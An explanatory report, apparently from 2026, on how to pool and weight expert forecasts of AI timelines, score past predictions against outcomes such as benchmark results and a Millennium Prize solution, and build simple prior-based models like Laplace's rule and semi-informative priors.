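The three experts' odds are about 0.020, 0.25 and 2.33. The cube root of their product is 0.228, which gives a probability of 19%.

The median and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree here only by coincidence. If the most sceptical expert had answered 0.02% instead of 2%, the geometric mean would have fallen well below the median, which would not have changed.

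| Rule | 2%, 20%, 70% | 0.02%, 20%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 31% | 30% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19% | 5% |

The sceptic now thinks the event is a hundred times less likely. If she has good reasons for that, a rule that hardly responds to the change wastes her knowledge. But people tend to be overconfident, and someone filling in a form may not have thought much about the difference between 2% and 0.02%. If she answered carelessly, the geometric mean of odds would still let her answer outweigh her two colleagues' answers.

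Adamczewski could not apply this rule to ESPAI's data because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled result zero. One remedy is to winsorise the answers, which means replacing the most extreme ones with less extreme ones. For ESPAI's questions, the linear pool roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. The invented example behaves similarly, since raising the sceptic's 2% to 10% gives a geometric result of 29%. Adamczewski considers winsorising at 10% and 90% extreme for a survey that asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% points.

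The rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose all three experts learn of a result that doubles the odds of arrival by 2040. Their probabilities rise to 4%, 33% and 82%, and the linear pool is 40%. But pooling the original answers first gives 31%, and doubling those odds gives 47%. The geometric mean of odds gives 31% whether the odds are doubled before or after pooling.

On the other hand, the linear pool keeps probabilities consistent when experts divide the future into periods, and the median may not.

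| | By 2035 | 2036–2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second expert | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Third expert | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The medians add up to only 60%. The organisers can avoid this by first taking medians of the cumulative probabilities, which are 20% by 2035 and 80% by 2060, and then subtracting.

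No rule for combining answers is best in every respect. The linear pool seems reasonable for a large survey like ESPAI, which is meant to describe the views of a profession and contains many hasty answers. The geometric mean of odds is better suited to a handful of experts who have thought carefully about small probabilities and are prepared to defend them to an interviewer.

### Extremising

Forecasters sometimes extremise a pooled probability, which means pushing it further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds O to a power a greater than 1:

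P = Oᵃ / (1 + Oᵃ)

With a = 2, a pooled 70% becomes 84% and a pooled 20% becomes 6%.

The case for extremising is that each expert may know something the others don't. Suppose three experts all start at 50%, and each then runs a separate experiment whose result triples the odds. Each expert's estimate is now 75%, so every pooling rule also gives 75%. But someone who knew all three results would multiply the original odds by 27 and arrive at 96%. Extremising with a = 3 gives the same answer. If the three experts had instead read about the same experiment, 75% would be correct, and extremising would count one result three times.

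Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave a second justification in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Random error near the ends of the scale mostly pushes answers inward, because nobody can answer below 0% or above 100%, so the mean tends to be too close to 50%. The median does not have this problem. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament, extremised its forecasts of world events. It had many questions that resolved within months, so it could use past results to estimate how much to extremise.

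AI timelines lack these advantages. Researchers mostly know the same papers and test scores, so their answers draw on much of the same information. Nobody has a set of resolved AGI dates from which to estimate *a*. Individual overconfidence is also a reason to move probabilities the other way.

Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction because it pushes the forecast away from 50%, while separate pieces of evidence should push it away from where the experts started, which may not be 50%. Suppose three experts each thought arrival by 2040 had a 10% chance, and each then found independent evidence that raised this to 40%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 6, so all three together would raise the probability to 96%. Extremising the pooled 40% with a = 2 would instead lower it to 31%.

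If an analyst extremised a whole timeline, the median date would not change, since odds of 1 remain 1 at any power, but the curve would become steeper around it. With a = 2, ESPAI's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 would fall to about 1% without any new evidence. That early probability is the part of the forecast that matters most to a government deciding whether to prepare for early arrival.

### Cooke's classical model

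The rules so far treat all experts equally. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke described a way to weight them by performance, which he called the classical model. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer about ten or more seed questions. The organisers know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives the values she thinks it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

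These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of true values should fall below her lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above her highest. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. The model measures the difference between them as:

I(s, p) = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom:

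C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges so wide that they were useless, so the model also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, let L and U be the ends of an interval that covers every expert's answers with a small margin. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be one expert's three values, with q₀ = L and q₄ = U. Her information score is the average over all questions of:

J = ln(U − L) + Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁))

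Her weight is w = C × J, or zero if C is below a cutoff, which the organisers usually choose to give the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The result is a linear pool with unequal weights:

F(t) = Σₑ wₑFₑ(t) / Σₑ wₑ

Suppose two experts, Amara and Bruno, each answer ten seed questions. For Amara, one true value falls below her range, four fall in the lower middle interval, five in the upper middle and none above. Her calibration score is 0.68. For Bruno, the numbers are three, two, two and three, so six of the ten true values fall outside ranges that should have contained nine. His score is 0.002. Even if Bruno's ranges are narrow enough to give him twice Amara's information score, Amara gets more than 99% of the weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds between experts, while halving the width of every range adds only about 0.6 to the information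 score, so an expert can't easily make up for overconfidence by giving narrower ranges.

There is a lot of evidence about the model, but researchers dispute what it shows. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one, but this test was easy to pass because it used the same seed questions that had determined the weights. True answers to the questions of interest are rarely available, so Robert Clemen had reanalysed 14 earlier studies in 2008 by leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting it with weights from the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be luck. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to the model, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises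 her weight for that question.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. Their statistical accuracy on the new questions was lower, but their combined score was higher because their ranges carried about twice as much information. Cooke was also evaluating his own method, so he is not a neutral judge. The evidence suggests performance weighting usually gives a sharper but somewhat less reliable forecast. That trade-off might suit an engineer choosing a safety margin for a familiar machine, but it suits AI timelines less well, because the main worry there is that the ranges are already too narrow.

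### Seed questions for AI timelines

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field and resembles the main question they will be asked. Short-term AI forecasts are the obvious candidates. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, including scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. LEAP's question about the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 will soon have an answer too. Organisers could ask experts for 5%, 50% and 95% values on questions like these and use them to calculate Cooke's scores.

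However, people who agree about next year may disagree about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end-of-2026 time horizon of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, but the groups' median dates for an eight-hour horizon ranged from 2028 to 2037. Using the 2026 forecast as a seed question would do little to show which group to trust about the later date.

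AI results in the same year also tend to move together, but the chi-square test assumes that seed questions are independent. Suppose an expert gives sensible ranges for ten benchmark scores, and one new training method pushes all ten above her 95th percentiles. The formula gives her a calibration score below one in a trillion. If the scores rise and fall together, this would happen to a well-calibrated expert about one time in twenty.

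The past 18 months illustrate this problem. According to Todd, AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic about that period, while most other groups expected slower progress than occurred. Weighting people by the accuracy of those forecasts would favour those who predict the earliest dates for AGI. Some of them may understand AI better than their critics, but anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after a period when it was rapid.

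Seed questions from different years and different parts of the problem would help. They could cover chip production, spending on data centres, robot reliability, and how quickly companies adopt new software. Organisers could also use little-known episodes from the history of AI, such as how many years AI systems took to go from a poor score to human level on a particular speech or vision benchmark. These would test whether experts give wide enough ranges over a decade or more, provided they didn't remember the answers. Using the results to judge forecasts of HLMI would still require a large extrapolation. Cooke's weights seem more useful for a forecast of AI abilities in 2028 than for one of full automation, though a bad enough score would be a reason to distrust an expert's narrow range even for long timelines.

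### When opinion falls into two camps

In ESPAI's 2023 data on FAOL, Adamczewski found that the answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The linear pool reaches 50% in 2110. Many respondents are nearly certain in opposite directions, but a reader who hears only this date might think most are unsure whether FAOL will have arrived by then.

A 50% date is also unstable when opinion divides like this. For example, 100 respondents might split into an early camp, all certain that FAOL will arrive between 2030 and 2045, and a late camp, all certain that it will arrive between 2100 and 2200. The linear pool reaches 50% just before 2045 if the early camp has 51 people, but only after 2100 if it has 49. The 50% date would therefore move by more than half a century if two people changed their minds, or if two people from the late camp had answered the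 survey in place of two from the early camp. The median rule has the same weakness.

Adamczewski found no such pair of clusters in the HLMI answers, which are less divided, but similar splits appear between forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, compared with 2047 in ESPAI. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Averaging these into a date around 2037 would combine different events and give an outcome that few of the forecasters expect. A government that believed the early forecasts would act immediately, while one that believed the late ones might first spend a decade on research and training. Preparing for 2037 could be too late if the early forecasts are right and wasteful if the late ones are.

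Adamczewski publishes the spread of individual curves alongside the pooled one. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. This spread shows how much respondents disagree, which the confidence interval in ESPAI's earlier charts doesn't measure.

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from how the questions were worded. The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years in the fixed-years format, but a 50% chance within 70 years in the fixed-probabilities format. Two people with the same vague opinion could therefore end up in different clusters because they were given different formats. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. Plotting the two formats separately would show how much of the split remains within each, and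 interviews could establish whether people at either extreme would defend their answers.

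## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had named the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had since solved only one. In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved another, about the equations of fluid flow. The experts' forecast may still have been reasonable, because when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Judging forecasters requires many forecasts with known outcomes and a fair way to grade each one.

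### Grading a single probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, published the best-known one in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The experts' 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81. If no problem had been solved by the end of 2027, it would have scored only 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

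The logarithmic score is −ln(x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The 10% forecast scores 2.30, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The two rules differ most near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster lowers her probability from 1% to 0.1% and the event then happens, her Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, but her logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. If she had forecast 0%, her logarithmic penalty would be infinite.

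Under both rules, a forecaster expects her best score if she states what she believes. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so her expected score is lowest, which is best, when she states what she believes. If she believes 30%, stating 30% gives her an expected score of 0.21, and stating 10% gives her 0.25. Her expected logarithmic score, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. It is 0.61 if she states 30% and 0.76 if she states 10%.

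Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believed the event had a 30% chance would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4p, so her best answer would be 0%. A prize for first place can also encourage misreporting, even under a good rule, since a forecaster may need extreme answers and some luck to beat everyone else.

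### Predictions without probabilities

Most early predictions of human-level AI gave a date but no probability, so nobody can score them as probability forecasts. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A 1964 RAND panel expected a machine with an IQ above 150 by about 1990.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 they collected, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were spread much like non-experts', and the predictions that had already failed looked similar to those whose dates had not yet come.

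Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison suggests that expertise had little effect on the dates people predicted, which is a reason to doubt that experts were using any special knowledge. But their collection consisted largely of people who had chosen to announce a date, and such people may have been unusually confident. The comparison also could not test the accuracy of long-term predictions, since nobody in 2012 could check a prediction for 2040. Journalists sometimes cite this research against newer surveys. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, for example, mentions a 2012 study and describes it as finding that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's.

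### The tournament of 2022

Karger and colleagues' 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, who worked in teams. According to a summary by Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, some team members pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for possible obstacles, while others pointed out that machine-learning researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

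The recent trend was the better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI achieved. Three are on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table also includes Brier scores, calculated by treating each result as a yes-or-no event.

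| Result | Domain experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The experts and the superforecasters both did much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but forecasters who expect more progress will score better on questions where AI beat expectations.

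The questions on climate technology provide a check, because progress there was slower than expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better scores on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own field.

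Across the 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical individual did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But predicting no change in AI test scores would have been a serious mistake, so a good average score across many subjects can include bad forecasts about AI. The median of people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat extending the trend.

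Forecasts of AI progress haven't always been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates that researchers gave for 32 milestones in the 2016 round of ESPAI with what had happened about six years later, and rates the forecasts "just right" overall. In an AI tournament on Metaculus, people competing for money underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis by a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The direction of the error has varied with the period and the quantity being forecast, so moving every forecast earlier to correct for recent mistakes could create a new error.

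### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results. The forecasters were mostly enthusiasts recruited through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score about 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
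| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are impressive for a year in which most of the scores changed enormously. However, the FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because some people answered after learning about most of the unexpected progress. Dean and Lifland kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and during that time OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

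The same people did less well on questions that weren't about test scores. They gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomous action. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, about the same as if they had answered 50% each time.

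The forecasters also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. The survey form gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even a forecaster who started there and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

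LEAP's early forecasts look slower still. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives a median expert forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. Half of all outcomes should fall above the median forecast, so this result alone doesn't show an error. But only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, so most gave a score that high less than an even chance by 2030, four years after AI reached it.

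| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (LEAP experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | About 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

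Todd, who belongs to the panel, made some of the same mistakes. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast for any group, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasts assumed a speed between the old trend and the new one. Todd also reports misjudging how scores rise on a hard test. If a score goes from 2% to 4%, after two more periods of the same length it will be 16% if it keeps doubling, but only 8% if it keeps rising by two points.

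In Todd's comparison, the public underestimated recent progress about as badly as the superforecasters did, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the results partly vindicate Todd. But the comparison includes Todd's own bad forecasts, and anyone can check most of the figures.

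### A problem expected to last until 2054

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, by around 2050. In the December 2024 round, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem less than two years later. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that mathematicians dispute the credit, but the dispute would not move the date by decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, on 20 November 2026.

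ESPAI counts a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could do it within a year, which makes the error slightly larger. OpenAI had the solution in September 2026, so the task must have been feasible by about the autumn of 2025, less than a year after the respondents answered.

LEAP's panellists, who answered later, did better. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, for Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. One event decided all three scores, so they aren't independent evidence. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter less than 30%. Todd's own forecast was 7% by December 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding something new.

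Milestones that arrive early are overrepresented among forecasts that people can already check. Suppose that in 2024 researchers gave a median date of 2054 for two achievements, and that one came in 2026 while the other will come in 2090. The first error is already obvious, but the second won't be clear for decades, and until then the only resolved forecast is the one whose date was too late. This doesn't excuse the forecasts about mathematics, but it means that a list of milestones already reached can't show how often researchers expect things too soon. Questions with a fixed closing date, such as what the highest score will be by the end of 2025, avoid the problem because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow.

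### How AI 2027 has held up

Unlike most scenarios of rapid progress, AI 2027 gives many figures for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, checked the figures for 2025. They gave each quantity a multiplier, where 1 means progress kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Overall, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

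In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would come between about August 2027 and December 2028. These dates assume that later stages would slow in the same proportion as the early ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not make that assumption in February, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

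The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June. The estimated speedup of AI research from AI was also lower than in the scenario, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start. That part of the shortfall reflects an error about conditions in early 2025 rather than about later progress.

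The overall figure depends partly on grading choices. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, although they consider this a worse measure. METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

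People may grade their own work generously, but these two published a result that was unfavourable to their scenario, along with a spreadsheet of every prediction. The scenario gave no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. It described the course of events its creators thought most likely, which Todd notes was faster than their median forecast. Progress at 75% of the scenario's speed could therefore be close to what they expected. Their expectations were certainly much closer to actual progress than most LEAP experts' forecasts were.

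### Dates that came too soon

Predictions about products and jobs have often been too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. LEAP's median expert expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, eighteen years after Brin's prediction.

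Developers had working prototypes of self-driving cars early on, but took much longer to make a car that could deal safely with unusual events, in many cities and without anyone ready to take over. A forecaster who had looked only at how well the cars drove on an ordinary day would have expected a driverless service much too soon.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth forecast, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, was marked as a success.

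That 20% success rate seems to conflict with Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Part of the reason is that the site is meant to record the loudest public predictions, and bold predictions attract more attention than careful ones. Marking forecasts as right or wrong also ignores the size of the error, so a prediction that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Under Todd's rule of six to eighteen months, many leaders' predictions would count as misses but would still be more useful than a forecast that was ten years too late.

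Vague wording also makes the grades less reliable. The site counts Altman's prediction about agents in 2025 as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar statement in AI 2027, that AIs that year would function more like employees, to be fairly accurate. Without an agreed definition of an AI agent joining the workforce, a grader can reasonably decide either way.

Applying Todd's rule to AGI would also be rash, because the evidence for it covers short-term predictions, mostly about coding, mathematics and revenue. Under the rule, a leader's prediction of AGI within two years would become two to six years. But the history of driverless cars suggests that delays can be much longer when a system has to work reliably in the physical world.

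### From test scores to AGI

People who expected fast AI progress have forecast recent test scores better than people who expected slow progress. This may be only weak evidence for their early AGI dates, because two studies have compared short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs, and neither found much connection.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, because the estimates were of catastrophe rather than AI's arrival, and most of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI's comparison of the 2025 forecasters is more direct evidence. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally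 accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The comparison covers only one year, and few of the forecasters had very late dates.

This is partly because people who agree about test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about whether benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards HLMI, so Erdil could still hold his view if AI scored 95% on every benchmark next year.

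Suppose, for example, that someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. She thinks test scores have a 90% chance of rising faster now than most people predicted if AGI will arrive by then, and a 60% chance if it won't. If the scores do rise that fast, her odds of AGI by 2040 go up by a factor of 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, and her probability rises from 30% to 39%. If she agreed with Erdil that fast-rising scores were equally likely in both cases, her probability would stay at 30%.

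She could easily overcount the evidence. If she treated MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad as four independent surprises, she would multiply the odds by 1.5 four times and arrive at 68%. But all four results came largely from improvements in large language models, so a forecaster who underestimated those improvements in 2022 would have been wrong about all four. Similarly, a future slowdown could make today's most accurate forecasters all wrong at once.

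ESPAI respondents don't seem to connect near-term milestones closely with HLMI. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the dates for 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. These changes would probably be more similar if respondents derived their HLMI dates from their expectations about particular tasks.

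The gap between benchmark scores and usefulness varies by field. RE-Bench is meant to measure AI research ability, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research can involve many parallel jobs and millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't establish that AI can do a researcher's job. In mathematics, success on FrontierMath was soon followed by solutions to famous open problems, so the gap Todd had expected turned out to be small. Mathematics may be a favourable case because a computer can check a proof. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, and it has grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, but a company can earn a great deal from software that helps workers without replacing them.

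Long-range answers can also be too unstable for a good short-range record to be much of a guide to them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but in a survey shortly afterwards their median for AGI by 2070 was only 13%, as Hadshar reports. The probability fell despite the later deadline, though the second question had a stricter definition, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply, and it offered no reward for accuracy. A reader who knew that these people had been accurate about hydrogen prices or test scores still couldn't tell which figure to use.

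Some of the tournament's longer-range questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. Their respective Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he has, and 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he hasn't. The difference in the second case is too small to help much in deciding which group to believe about 2050.

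## Forecasting models and the judgements inside them

The arithmetic in a forecasting model is often simple enough for a reader to check, but experts have to guess the inputs that nobody has measured. The table lists five models, from the simplest to the most detailed.

| Model | What goes in | What the forecaster calculates | Main expert guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Years of failure so far | Chance of success in the coming years | When to start counting |
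| Semi-informative priors | Years of failure, growth in research and computing power | The same | Chance of success in the first year |
| Biological anchors | Trends in spending, computing prices and software | Year in which someone can afford to train advanced AI | How much computation the training needs |
| Time-horizon extrapolation | Test results on software tasks | Year in which AI completes tasks of a chosen length | Which length matters, and whether the pace will last |
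| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, coding speed, revenue, computing power | Dates for automated coding and automated AI research | Present speedup from AI, speedup needed, effect on research |

### A prior from past failure

The simplest model uses only the fact that people have tried to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and haven't yet succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a record of failures into a probability. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first attempt all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is:

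∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

The probability of n + m failures is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years will fail too, so the chance of success within those m years is:

P = m / (n + m + 1)

After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% only after 71 years, in 2097.

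The rule gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956 it would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The starting date is also debatable. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, would count 14 failures and get 40% for the next decade.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a more flexible version called semi-informative priors. The forecaster chooses f, the chance of success in the first year, instead of accepting 50%:

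P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Davidson estimated f from the record of comparable efforts, such as serious scientific fields' attempts to build a particular technology and mathematicians' attempts to resolve well-known conjectures. His central estimate was about 1 in 300.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% |
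| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

Counting by years treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. Davidson therefore also counted attempts by the growth of research and computing power. As a simplified example, suppose the next ten years will contain as much AI research as the past 70 did. Those ten years then count as 70 average past years, and if f is 1/300, the probability rises from 2.6% to 16%. Davidson weighed several such versions and arrived at roughly 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

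Davidson deliberately left out almost everything researchers know about present AI systems, so these figures are only a starting point. Forecasters who start from different figures can agree about what the recent evidence means and still disagree widely about the next decade. Suppose two forecasters both think recent progress was five times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as it would be otherwise. The one who starts from 2.6% ends at 12%, and the one who starts from Laplace's 12% ends at 41%.

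### Biological anchors

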